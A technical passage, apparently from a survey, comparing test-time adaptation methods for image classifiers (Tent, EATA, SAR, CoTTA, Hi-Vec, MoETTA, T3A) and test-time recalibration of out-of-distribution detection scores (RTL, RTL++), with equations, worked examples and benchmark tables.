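Such pulls roughly cancel in a batch with many classes, but they add up when one class dominates the batch or when severe drift has already biased the model towards one class.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Adapt in the Wild* when they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-C images under the most severe Gaussian noise. The model gradually came to predict one class for every image. Its gradients first grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero, which explains why a collapsed model doesn't recover by itself, since too little gradient remains to change its weights. At medium severity, the gradients stayed in a stable range and the model kept working.

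Three properties of a stream make collapse more likely, and in a network with batch normalisation each of them also spoils the statistics:

- **Small batches.** Statistics from a few images are unreliable. With a single image, the layer sets the mean of every channel over that image to zero, which erases whatever the overall level of the channel revealed about the class.
- **Mixed shifts.** If a batch contains noisy, foggy and blurred images, one set of averages has to serve them all and may suit none of them.
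- **Class order.** In a batch that contains only dogs, the batch mean is the mean of dogs, and subtracting it removes part of what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The entropy loss then also pulls in one direction.

Tent can destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. At the highest severity, a frozen ResNet-50 with batch normalisation classifies 18.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly. With Tent, accuracy is 2.1% when the images arrive sorted by class and 0.1% (chance level for 1,000 classes) when they arrive one at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured 2.3% for Tent on a stream that mixes all 15 corruptions, in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They also ran Tent through one corruption after another without resetting it. After the first three, its accuracy fell rapidly on both clean and corrupted images, eventually to zero.

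Networks with *group normalisation* or *layer normalisation* avoid the statistical part of the problem because they compute means and variances within each input rather than across the batch. The trivial solution is still possible, however. On a mixed stream, Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 13.4%.

An average over corruptions can hide such a failure. On a class-ordered stream, Tent raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 29.9% to 47.3%, but accuracy under one of the noise types fell from 6.7% to 1.4%.

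### EATA: choose the images and protect the weights

EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues from 2022, keeps Tent's loss but multiplies it by a weight for each image:

S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off E₀ is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.76 for ImageNet. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets 0. The cut-off excludes images whose predicted class is mostly a guess. A second filter skips any image whose prediction closely resembles the running average of earlier predictions, on the grounds that the model would learn little from it.

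The third change is a penalty for moving away from the original weights θᵒ:

R = Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_iᵒ)²

Each ω_i measures how sensitive the original model's loss is to parameter i. It is the average squared gradient over a small set of undrifted images, with the original model's own predictions as labels. The parameters that matter most for undrifted images therefore become the hardest to change, so that adapting to fog doesn't ruin the model's accuracy on clear images.

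The entropy filter accounts for most of the improvement on drifted images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the second filter reduced it only to 65.0%. The second filter mainly saves computation, since skipped images need no gradient. The penalty hardly changes accuracy on drifted images, but it keeps accuracy on clean ones close to its original level.

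The penalty needs undrifted images, and a deployed system may not know which of its inputs are undrifted. Niu and colleagues suggest selecting them with an OOD detector, and found about 300 to be enough. But *RDumb* (2023) points out that EATA's official code calculates the weights ω_i from clean ImageNet validation images, which contradicts the premise that the method uses only inputs that arrive during deployment. A company that trained its own model can easily keep a few hundred images, but one that received the model without data cannot, so the published results may be somewhat too favourable for its situation.

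The next table gives average accuracy at the highest corruption severity for a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. Each corruption was tested separately, in shuffled batches, and the resettable methods were reset before each one. The averages are calculated from the per-corruption errors that Niu and colleagues published.

| Method | Accuracy | Gradient computations per 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
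| Frozen model | 18.0% | 0 |
| MEMO | 23.9% | 3,200,000 |
| New normalisation statistics | 33.5% | 0 |
| Tent | 42.6% | 50,000 |
| EATA | 47.8% | about 25,000 |

These are favourable conditions. On the mixed stream, EATA still beat the frozen model, by 26.6% to 18.0%. On a class-ordered stream with batch normalisation, it fell to 0.9%, below even Tent, because selecting images does not correct batch statistics that come from a single class.

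### SAR: make the update less sensitive

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which therefore starts from networks with group or layer normalisation. SAR also keeps EATA's entropy cut-off, which excludes high-entropy images, because many of the large gradients that precede a collapse come from those images. Some images with large gradients still get through, so SAR also tries to make the model less sensitive to them.

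For the remaining images, it first computes the gradient g of the entropy and takes a trial step in the direction that makes the entropy *worse*:

θ′ = θ + ρ g/‖g‖

SAR then computes the gradient at θ′ and applies it to the original weights θ. This favours flat regions, where the entropy stays low even if the weights move a little, so one bad update does less damage. The extra gradient adds little computing time because the filter removes so many images. In one test on 50,000 images, SAR took 115 seconds, Tent took 110 seconds and MEMO took more than 15 hours.

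SAR also has an emergency reset. It tracks a running average of the entropy loss and restores the original weights when that average falls below a small threshold, since collapsed models are abnormally confident. The reset triggered only three times in all the experiments that Niu and colleagues describe in 2025, but SAR still performed poorly in some cases. On a class-ordered stream with one type of distortion, it left the ResNet-50 with 7.1% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for the frozen model. A model can evidently lose most of its accuracy without its entropy falling low enough to trigger the reset.

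### CoTTA: learn from a slower copy

Tent's loss is what results when a model uses its own current prediction as the training target, so an error in the prediction immediately becomes an error in the target. CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed for surroundings that keep changing, separates the two roles. A *student* model learns from the predictions of a *teacher*, and the teacher's weights θ′ are a moving average of the student's weights θ:

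loss = −Σ_c p_teacher(c) log p_student(c)

θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ

The student and the teacher both start as copies of the original model, and the user receives the teacher's predictions. CoTTA treats low confidence from the original model as a sign of strong drift. In that case, it averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image to produce the student's target. After each step, CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their original values. If every weight had a 1% chance of being reset at each step, about 37% of them would go 100 steps without a reset. Because the resets keep pulling the student back towards the original model, CoTTA can train all the weights, whereas Tent and EATA train only the normalisation layers.

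*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) reports mixed results for methods that update weights from unlabelled inputs. On a changing stream, CoTTA improved the model only moderately at first but later overtook the other methods. EATA had the highest average accuracy, both when each shift came separately and when the shifts followed one another.

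Benchmarks cover only the early part of a deployed system's life. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the corrupted CIFAR-10 sequence 100 times. CoTTA eventually performed worse than a more rigid alternative, even with a smoothing factor of 0.9999, which moves the teacher only 0.01% of the distance to the student at each update. This is unsurprising, because the original model's direct share in such a moving average falls to 37% after 10,000 updates and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. A slow teacher delays the accumulation of errors and the random resets counteract it, but errors can still build up over a long enough stream.

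### Results on harder streams

The same 2025 paper by Niu and colleagues adds two further safeguards to SAR and calls the result SAR². They act on the features, where signs of collapse show up early. SAR² stores one average feature vector for each predicted class and updates it as images arrive. One penalty discourages different features from carrying the same information. The other takes the average of all the class averages and asks the classifier to be as *uncertain* as possible about it:

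I = log C − H(p_centre)

Here C is the number of classes and p_centre is the prediction for that central point. A fair classifier should have no preference there, so I is zero, and I is higher for a classifier that leans towards one class. Because SAR² keeps an average for classes missing from the current batch, it can calculate the penalty even when images arrive one at a time or sorted by class.

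The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In each cell, the first figure is for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and the second for a vision transformer. ReCAP, another recent method, selects images before minimising their entropy.

| Method | Sorted by class | One image at a time | All corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6% / 29.9% | 30.6% / 29.9% | 30.6% / 29.9% |
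| MEMO | 31.3% / 39.1% | 31.2% / 39.1% | 31.2% / 39.1% |
| Tent | 22.0% / 47.3% | 21.5% / 47.7% | 13.4% / 16.5% |
| EATA | 31.6% / 49.9% | 36.5% / 46.6% | 38.1% / 55.7% |
| SAR | 37.2% / 58.0% | 34.5% / 56.3% | 38.3% / 57.1% |
| ReCAP | 45.8% / 63.0% | 46.4% / 65.7% | 41.5% / 59.4% |
| SAR² | 51.7% / 64.6% | 53.8% / 67.4% | 43.3% / 61.2% |

MEMO's results hardly change from column to column because it resets the model for each image. With the later methods, a model can learn from difficult streams without collapsing. On the transformer, SAR² more than doubles the frozen model's accuracy in all three settings.

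These results warrant some caution because the developers of SAR and SAR² ran the tests. They used learning rates four to five times as high for SAR² as for SAR, so the new penalties may not explain the whole difference between the two. On the transformer, SAR² leads ReCAP by less than two percentage points. SAR² also takes about twice as long as Tent because it uses every image and computes two gradients for each.

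The hardest test presented images in class order and ran through a sequence of corruptions without resetting the model. With the ResNet-50, SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, slightly below the 30.6% that the frozen model gets on class-ordered streams, and SAR² reached 49.3%. Several methods that do well in the table, including ReCAP, fell close to zero on some of the later corruptions. A benchmark that resets the model after every corruption is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform over months of use. Scheduled resets are a simple precaution to consider when deciding whether to adapt at all. These figures don't measure how the updates affect the detection of unknown classes, because every test image belonged to one of the 1,000 known classes.

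### Vision-language models and language models

A *vision-language model* such as CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". An adaptation method can therefore adjust the text prompt instead of the image network. Test-time prompt tuning, a method from 2022, applies MEMO's objective to a single image but changes only the numbers that represent the prompt. It averages predictions over only the altered views with the lowest entropy, and it returns to the original prompt before the next image.

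CLIPTTA, from 2025, adapts to batches and replaces the entropy loss with a contrastive loss similar to the one used to train CLIP. The loss is low when each image matches its own predicted caption better than it matches the captions of the other images in the batch. If all n images had the same caption, no caption would match better than any other and the loss would be high, around log n, so a collapse no longer minimises the loss. But a batch that contains only one class also produces identical captions, so the loss alone can't distinguish a correct answer from a collapsed one.

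Language models have a more natural training signal, because text supplies its own targets. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones, and its *perplexity* on a text of T tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training a model to lower its perplexity on the unlabelled inputs, such as a run of questions from a specialised field. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also prioritises inputs with high perplexity, whereas EATA and SAR discard images with high entropy. For an image classifier, high entropy means that the guess used as the training target is probably wrong. In text, the target is the actual next token, so a surprising one is reliable evidence of how people in that field write. The model also can't reach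 low perplexity by predicting the same token everywhere. But because it learns to predict the questions, it may become familiar with the wording of medical questions without answering them more accurately.

Other methods train a language model during use even when there is no drift to adapt to. Test-time reinforcement learning (2025) has a model answer the same unlabelled question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Researchers use this extra training on the test questions to raise scores on mathematics problems, which may be just like those in the original training data. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the method can cope with a changed environment. Like entropy minimisation, the method also reinforces errors, because it rewards the wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

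Running the same procedure on undrifted inputs helps show how much of its benefit comes from correcting for drift. MEMO reduced a small network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 22.5% to 19.6%, but it also reduced the error on the uncorrupted test images, from 9.2% to 7.3%. Much of its benefit on the corrupted images may therefore have little to do with drift. Replacing the normalisation statistics, by contrast, brings little benefit until the inputs change, because the frozen statistics already fit undrifted images.

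## What does multi-head adaptation mean?

"Multi-head adaptation" has no settled definition. In its plainest sense, it describes a network in which several heads take part in the adaptation. A looser sense also covers methods that instead keep several copies of other parts of the network for much the same purpose.

Vishwakarma and colleagues call MEMO a multi-head method, which doesn't match the MEMO paper. MEMO produces several predictions for each image by passing altered copies of it through one ordinary classifier with one head. Zhang and colleagues require only that the model output probabilities and have weights that a gradient step can change. The multi-head label could mislead an engineer into thinking that MEMO needs a specially built network, as some of the methods below do.

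### A second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built a network with a shared encoder and two heads. One head predicts the class. The other predicts whether a program has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which needs no human label because the program chose the rotation. Training minimises both losses together:

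min over θ_e, θ_m, θ_s of (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ_m(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + ℓ_s(x_i; θ_e, θ_s)]

Here θ_e stands for the encoder's weights, θ_m for the class head's and θ_s for the rotation head's. During use there is no label y, but the rotation loss ℓ_s is still available, so the method takes a gradient step on the encoder for each new image x:

θ_e ← θ_e − η ∇ℓ_s(x; θ_e, θ_s)

The class head then predicts from the new features. The standard version takes ten such steps on each image, then restores the original encoder. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated encoder.

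It isn't obvious that getting better at recognising rotations should improve classification. Let g_m and g_s be the gradients of the class loss and the rotation loss with respect to the encoder. If β limits how fast the gradient of the class loss can change, one step gives

ℓ_m(after) ≤ ℓ_m(before) − η g_m·g_s + (β/2) η² ‖g_s‖²

The class loss therefore falls if g_m·g_s is positive and the step size η is below 2 g_m·g_s / (β‖g_s‖²). Suppose g_m = (2, 1) and β = 1. If g_s = (1, −1), the dot product is 1, and any step size below 1 lowers the class loss. If g_s = (1, −3), the dot product is −1, and even a very small step raises the class loss.

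Sun and colleagues prove a version of this result for convex losses, which deep networks don't have, but their experimental results fit it well. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, the average product of the gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from the standard version and 0.89 with that from the online version. But calculating g_m requires the correct class, so an operator can't check the condition on unlabelled inputs. The condition could easily fail on satellite photographs, for example, which have no natural "up".

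On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe Gaussian noise, an ordinary network had an error of 50.5%, and joint training without adaptation lowered it only to 49.4%. Adaptation lowered it to 45.6% in the standard version and 25.8% in the online version. Most of the gain came from carrying over what the encoder had learned from earlier noisy images, which works only while the noise stays similar.

### Heads of different sizes

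Test-Time Training gives its two heads different tasks. Hi-Vec, the method introduced in *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025), gives several heads the same task but different numbers of encoder features. The smallest head uses only the first 8 features, the next uses the first 16, and so on up to all 512 features of a ResNet-18. Training minimises the sum of the heads' classification losses, which encourages the encoder to put the most useful information into the first few features.

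For each batch during use, Hi-Vec works as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy loss of each head's predictions, and the size of its gradient with respect to that head's weights.
2. Choose the head with the smallest gradient.
3. Measure how well the chosen head agrees with the others. If the average agreement is below a threshold, use the chosen head to predict and skip the adaptation.
4. Otherwise, update the encoder and the chosen head with an existing method such as Tent or SAR.
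5. Copy the chosen head's new weights into the matching part of any head with similar weights, and add a scaled portion of that head's old weights.

The last step gives the method its "task vectors", a term for weights, or differences between weights, that engineers add together to combine models.

Ambekar and colleagues take a small gradient as a sign that a head already suits the batch. That is plausible, but a gradient can be small for other reasons. For one image, its size is the length of the feature vector that the head uses multiplied by the slope of the entropy with respect to the logits. If all features have a similar magnitude and two heads make the same prediction, the gradient of the 512-feature head is about eight times that of the 8-feature head, so the rule favours small heads. The slope is also close to zero for very confident predictions, right or wrong. Niu and colleagues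 found that gradients almost vanish in a collapsed model, so the rule could select a collapsed head. In practice, the rule chooses different heads for different batches, so it doesn't always pick the smallest one.

To measure agreement, Hi-Vec uses the *mutual information* between the predictions p* of the chosen head and the predictions p of another:

I(p*; p) = H(p*) − H(p* | p)

This is the reduction in uncertainty about one head's prediction from knowing the other's. It differs from agreement in the everyday sense. If one head answered "cat" whenever the other answered "dog", and the reverse, the mutual information would be high although the heads never agreed. If both heads correctly labelled every image in a batch "dog", it would be zero, because there would be no uncertainty to reduce. Hi-Vec might therefore refuse to adapt to a harmless batch with only one class in it. (Given how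 entropy minimisation behaves on such batches, that may be no bad thing.)

The main test used corrupted CIFAR-10 images with outliers mixed into the batches. The best results came from combining Hi-Vec with STAMP, an adaptation method that keeps a memory of reliable inputs. With random noise as the outliers, accuracy on the familiar classes rose from 77.9% with STAMP alone to 83.6%, and the AUROC for separating familiar images from outliers rose from 83.2% to 91.4%. The new heads and the selection rule raised accuracy to 81.2%, adding weight sharing raised it to 82.4%, and adding the agreement check raised it to 83.6%. More than half of the accuracy gain therefore came from the retrained network and the choice of head.

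The gains with SAR are less consistent than the paper claims. Hi-Vec lowered SAR's AUROC on three of the four outlier sets, for example from 68.5% to 63.8% on noise. In a separate test with two CIFAR-10 classes left out of training, it raised SAR's AUROC from 66.0% to 74.9%. On ImageNet-C, Hi-Vec improved the accuracy of Tent, SAR and STAMP by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, a small gain given that it requires retraining a large network.

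### Several solutions to the same objective

Hi-Vec's heads become different during training. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from one ordinary model and lets several versions of it diverge during use, because minimising entropy doesn't single out one solution. With two classes, reversing the sign of a logit changes the probabilities from (p, 1 − p) to (1 − p, p) but leaves the entropy the same. A model that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat therefore has the same entropy as an equally confident model that gets them all right. Adaptation starts from a trained model, so it is unlikely to reverse every prediction, but it can reverse those for some group of images without increasing the loss.

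DeYO minimises entropy, but learns only from confident images on which scrambling the layout would clearly lower the probability of the predicted class. Five runs of DeYO on images with zoom blur, with only the random seed changed, ended with almost identical entropies, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, so an operator who chose among the five by entropy would have picked one of the worst.

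The proposed method keeps K = 3 copies of the normalisation layers' scales and shifts, while all the other weights stay fixed and shared. The copies start out identical, and different optimiser settings send them along different paths. Their joint loss is

L = (1/K) Σ_i ℓ(X; θ_i) + λ Ω(θ_1, …, θ_K)

where ℓ is the entropy loss of one copy and Ω pushes the copies apart. In the main variant, Ω measures how similarly the copies' losses respond to small changes in the pixels, which discourages the copies from all relying on the same parts of an image. (The published formula for Ω has a minus sign that would reward similarity, contrary to the explanation beside it.) Another variant rewards the copies for making different predictions. The system's answer combines the predictions of all three.

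The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. "Three copies" leaves out the Ω term.

| Stream and network | SAR | DeYO | Three copies | Three copies with Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time, vision transformer | 55.3% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Sorted by class, ResNet-50 | 35.9% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| Mixed corruptions, vision transformer | 57.8% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
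| Mixed corruptions, ResNet-50 | 38.1% | 31.4% | 33.1% | 34.4% |

On the transformer, most of the gain over DeYO comes from simply having three copies. On the mixed stream with the ResNet, SAR is still clearly better than the new method, although Shamsi and colleagues describe their result there as a 3% improvement over the best earlier one.

The largest gains came where a single run was least predictable. On zoom-blurred images arriving one at a time, DeYO averaged 38.4% on the transformer. Three copies reached 47.2%, and the variant that rewards different predictions reached 54.8%. This supports the idea that part of the problem is chance variation between runs. It also suggests that the method helps less when all runs reach similar results, and combining three copies can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

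### A choice of normalisation settings

Keeping every copy active triples the computation. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead selects one set of normalisation settings for each image. It is designed for mixed streams, in which noisy images might need one change to the weights and foggy images another.

To measure the conflict, they adapted a model separately to each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C with Tent and compared the directions of the weight changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the 15 changes were equally large, their average would have a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with a typical one of them, so one shared update would suit most corruptions fairly well. But at least one corruption had a similarity near zero with some of the others, and a shared update could work poorly for it.

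MoETTA gives each layer-normalisation step in a vision transformer several *experts*, which are small sets of offsets to the original scale γ₀ and shift β₀. If x̂ is the normalised input and the layer chooses expert k, its output is

(γ₀ + Δγ_k) x̂ + (β₀ + Δβ_k)

The offsets start at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. A small linear *router* takes the average of the image's patch features and gives each expert a probability, and the layer uses only the most probable expert. During use, the method trains the routers and offsets to reduce entropy, while γ₀ and β₀ stay fixed. Like EATA, it discards images with high entropy.

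A router could learn to send every image to the same expert, leaving the others unused. A second loss, N Σ_i F_i P_i, discourages this, where N is the number of experts, F_i is the share of the batch that goes to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts, the loss is 1 when they share the images equally and 4 when one expert gets every image with probability 1. But an even split doesn't guarantee that the experts specialise. The routers start with random weights and get no corruption labels, so specialisation has to come from the entropy loss. Until it does, each expert learns from only a fraction of the stream and may gain little from the split.

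The motivation for MoETTA was a strong earlier method's drop in accuracy from 71.3% on separate corruptions to 65.9% on mixed ones. Fan and colleagues tested MoETTA on the usual mixture of ImageNet-C corruptions and on two new benchmarks. *Potpourri* adds drawings, artistic renderings and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, and *potpourri+* also adds clean images, to check whether the model loses accuracy on them. They report that MoETTA consistently outperformed strong earlier methods in all three settings.

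### Adjusting a single head

T3A shows how much an adaptation method can do without extra heads. Iwasawa and Matsuo introduced it in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (2021). In an ordinary linear head, each class has a list of weights, and the class's logit is high when the features point in a similar direction. T3A treats those weights as a *prototype*, a typical example of the class, and updates it from the inputs:

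1. Start a store for each class with the class's original weights, rescaled to length 1.
2. Add each new input's rescaled features to the store of its predicted class.
3. Keep only the entries with the lowest entropy in each store.
4. Use the average of each store as the class's new weights.

If fog moves the features of all cats in the same direction, the cat prototype moves with them. The encoder stays fixed, so T3A can't recover information that the fog has removed from the features. T3A needs no gradients, so it takes little compute and rules out the runaway weight updates that Tent can produce. But it still learns from its own predictions, so a dog that the model confidently labels a cat will pull the cat prototype in the wrong direction.

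Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four image collections that put a model in an unfamiliar setting, such as classifying sketches after learning from photographs, paintings and cartoons. T3A modestly improved average accuracy over the same networks without adjustment. These shifts differ from the corruptions in the other tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

### What the designs require

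| Method | What it has several of | Change to the original training | Extra work during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | Altered copies of the input | None | Predictions for every copy and one gradient step |
| Test-Time Training | Tasks, each with its own head | Train the encoder with both heads | One to ten gradient steps per image |
| Hi-Vec | Class heads of different sizes | Train all the heads together | A gradient calculation for each head |
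| Multi-Hypothesis | Copies of the normalisation parameters | None | About three times the computation of one model |
| MoETTA | Offsets to the normalisation parameters | None | A router in each adapted layer |
| T3A | Stored features for one head | None | Averages of the stored features |

A company that receives a finished model may be able to choose a method from the third column alone, since it can't use Test-Time Training or Hi-Vec without training the model again. The heads take little storage. Ambekar and colleagues estimate that theirs add about 0.5 million parameters to a ResNet-18, or 5%. That figure is consistent with a model that has 1,000 classes, and for a ten-class model the heads would add only about 5,000. A standard vision transformer with 86 million parameters has about 38,000 in its normalisation layers, so even ten MoETTA experts and their routers would add less than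 1%.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Hi-Vec increased Tent's total running time from 31 to 85 seconds and SAR's from 50 to 102 seconds. It added one second to STAMP's time, which was already almost 12 minutes.

### What disagreement reveals

Averaging several predictions for one image hides how much they disagree. Suppose three heads give the class "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.65, the same as if all three had given 0.65. But in the first case each head is confident and the answer depends on which one the system uses, while in the second all three are uncertain. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning that the answer isn't robust, and an operator might want a person to look at the image.

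How much the heads agree doesn't show whether the image belongs to a known class. They may disagree about a pedestrian half hidden by fog, but all give the same wrong label to a Chinese traffic sign that resembles a European one. Heads that share an encoder are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If three heads were each wrong on 20% of images independently, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%. If their errors come from the shared encoder, the figure could be close to 20%.

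Some disagreement also comes from the design. Hi-Vec's smallest head uses only 8 features, so it may well differ from the largest on a familiar image that requires a fine distinction, such as one between two breeds of dog. The loss in one Multi-Hypothesis variant directly rewards different predictions. The other designs offer less to compare, because Test-Time Training's two heads perform different tasks and MoETTA makes only one prediction per image.

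Hi-Vec is the only one of these methods that uses disagreement to decide whether an input is an outlier, and the evidence that this works is weak. Combined with SAR, it skipped adaptation on nearly half of the batches. But every batch in that test contained both outliers and familiar images, so the test can't show whether the check distinguishes a contaminated batch from a clean one. Skipping a whole batch also prevents the model from learning from the familiar images in it.

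## How can a detector's scores be recalibrated while the model stays fixed?

Tent, SAR and Hi-Vec change a detector's scores by changing the network that produces them. *Score recalibration* keeps the network fixed and replaces each raw score with a corrected one, so the class predictions don't change. In 2022, Fan and colleagues proposed a simple recalibration method called ETLT (test-time linear training), which fits a linear regression to a batch of test images. They published it again in 2024 as RTL (robust test-time linear method), with a theorem and a revised variant called RTL++.

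### A regression across the batch

RTL starts from an existing score, such as softmax or energy. For image i, let z_i be the features that enter the network's last layer and s_i the raw score. The method assumes

s_i = z_iᵀβ + ε_i

where β holds one weight per feature and ε_i is the error in the raw score. It estimates β by least squares over all the images in the batch:

β̂ = argmin_β Σ_i (s_i − z_iᵀβ)² = (ZᵀZ)†ZᵀS

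Z has one row of features per image, S lists the raw scores, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works even when some features are redundant. The new score of image i is the fitted value z_iᵀβ̂. The calculation needs no labels, training data or gradients.

Suppose four images have a single feature with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and raw scores of 3.5, 2, 3 and 4. The first image is an outlier about which the classifier is overconfident, so it outscores two of the three familiar images. The slope is

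β̂ = (1×3.5 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) = 32.5/30 = 1.083

and the new scores are 1.08, 2.17, 3.25 and 4.33. The outlier now comes last, as it should.

The example is easier than the real problem because it has only one feature, while a real network has hundreds and the regression has to find a useful combination of them. With one feature, the new scores can only follow that feature's order or reverse it. Here they can't reverse it, because the features and scores are all positive and the formula has no intercept. (With an intercept, a raw score above 4.33 for the outlier would reverse the order.)

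Fan and colleagues argue that the scores should be roughly linear in the features, because they come from logits, which are a linear function of the features. The supplement to the 2024 paper, *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reports Wilks' Λ, which for a single score equals the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. These values imply that, on ImageNet with four outlier datasets, the regression explains 36% to 47% of the variance in the softmax score and 54% to 62% in the energy score. All the relations are statistically significant, but with more than 50,000 images even a weak relation would be.

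A looser fit isn't necessarily bad for the method. If the relation were perfect, the fitted values would equal the raw scores and there would be nothing to correct. RTL helps when the part of the score it discards is mostly error.

### What it gains

With softmax as the raw score, Fan and colleagues reduced the miss rate, measured when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted, from 51.37% to 12.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.96% to 46.83% on ImageNet. Each CIFAR test mixed 10,000 familiar images with 2,000 from a single outlier dataset. The table gives Fan and colleagues' 2024 results for three raw scores, with the reduced ImageNet softmax figure listed as 46.85% instead of 46.83%. Each cell gives the miss rates for the raw score, RTL and RTL++, in that order.

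| Raw score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.4% / 12.3% / 13.5% | 80.2% / 51.6% / 43.7% | 77.0% / 46.9% / 46.0% |
| Energy | 33.0% / 18.0% / 16.1% | 73.5% / 60.6% / 58.1% | 71.0% / 57.4% / 56.1% |
| ODIN | 35.8% / 37.9% / 35.8% | 74.6% / 51.9% / 51.7% | 73.0% / 53.6% / 54.1% |

Softmax is the worst of the three raw scores on every dataset and the best after RTL, though only narrowly on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that the part RTL discards is mostly error, since softmax also has a weaker linear relation to the features than energy does.

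The exception is ODIN on CIFAR-10, where the average miss rate rose from 35.77% to 37.94% and AUROC fell from 91.0% to 86.1%. The miss rate changed much more on some individual test sets, rising from 15.9% to 37.1% on cropped scenes and falling from 32.5% to 19.0% on iSUN, another set of scenes. Fan and colleagues don't explain the exception, and it is harder to interpret because the row labeled "ODIN" covers two rather different scores, neither of which is the full method. In their CIFAR tests they perturbed the images but set the temperature to 1, which removes ODIN's temperature scaling. The commands in the official code, released by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) as *RTL*, use the same settings. On ImageNet they set the temperature to 1,000 and didn't perturb the images.

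The type of outlier affects corrected scores as much as uncorrected ones. On ImageNet, RTL reduced the softmax miss rate from 99.6% to 0.01% for random noise and from 63.7% to 21.0% for photographs of plants and animals. On ImageNet-O, a set of natural images that classifiers easily mistake for familiar ones, it reduced the miss rate only from 94.3% to 87.2%.

RTL also doesn't combine reliably with other corrections. ReAct, the activation-shaping method, reduced the miss rate of softmax on ImageNet to 70.2%, but adding RTL to it gave 67.8%, much worse than RTL alone. Combining RTL with ODIN did help, giving 48.9% against 53.3% for RTL alone. An engineer who already uses another correction would need to test it together with RTL.

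### Updating the regression as images arrive

A deployed system can't wait for the whole test set. The online version of RTL keeps two running sums and updates them with each batch:

A ← A + ZᵀZ

b ← b + ZᵀS

β̂ = A†b

It then scores the current batch with the new β̂. This gives the same result as a regression on all the images so far, without having to store them. For a network with 128 features, A is a 128-by-128 table of numbers. With 2,048 features, it has about 4.2 million numbers, or 17 megabytes at four bytes each.

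On CIFAR-10, the online version missed 15.1% of outliers with batches of 32 and 14.2% with batches of 1,024, compared with 12.3% when the regression used every image at once. Some of the gap probably arises because the system has to score the earliest images before the regression has much data to fit.

The regression learns only from the raw scores of a frozen network, so a wrong correction doesn't become training data for the next one. This kind of feedback can occur with a memory bank that stores inputs according to the detector's own decisions.

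However, the sums give old images as much weight as new ones. If a camera has processed 100,000 clear images, the first 1,000 foggy ones make up only about 1% of the data, and β̂ will hardly change. Fan and colleagues' tests don't reveal this problem because the type of input stays the same throughout each stream. An engineer could shrink the old sums slightly before each update so that recent images count for more, but the fit would then effectively be based on fewer images.

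### Leaving out suspect scores

One extremely wrong raw score can pull a least-squares fit a long way. RTL++ therefore adds a separate correction γ_i for each image:

min over β, γ of Σ_i [½(s_i − z_iᵀβ − γ_i)² + λ|γ_i|]

The penalty λ|γ_i| makes it costly to use these corrections, so most of them should stay at zero. With M = I − Z(ZᵀZ)†Zᵀ, which removes whatever the features can explain, the problem reduces to a standard *lasso*, a regression with this kind of penalty:

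min over γ of ½‖MS − Mγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

RTL++ then keeps the p% of images with the smallest |γ_i| and fits β again on those alone. In the toy example with a small λ, the lasso gives γ ≈ 2.5 for the overconfident outlier and zero for the other three images. If RTL++ drops the outlier, the slope becomes exactly 1 and the new scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The refit doesn't change the ranking, which was already correct.

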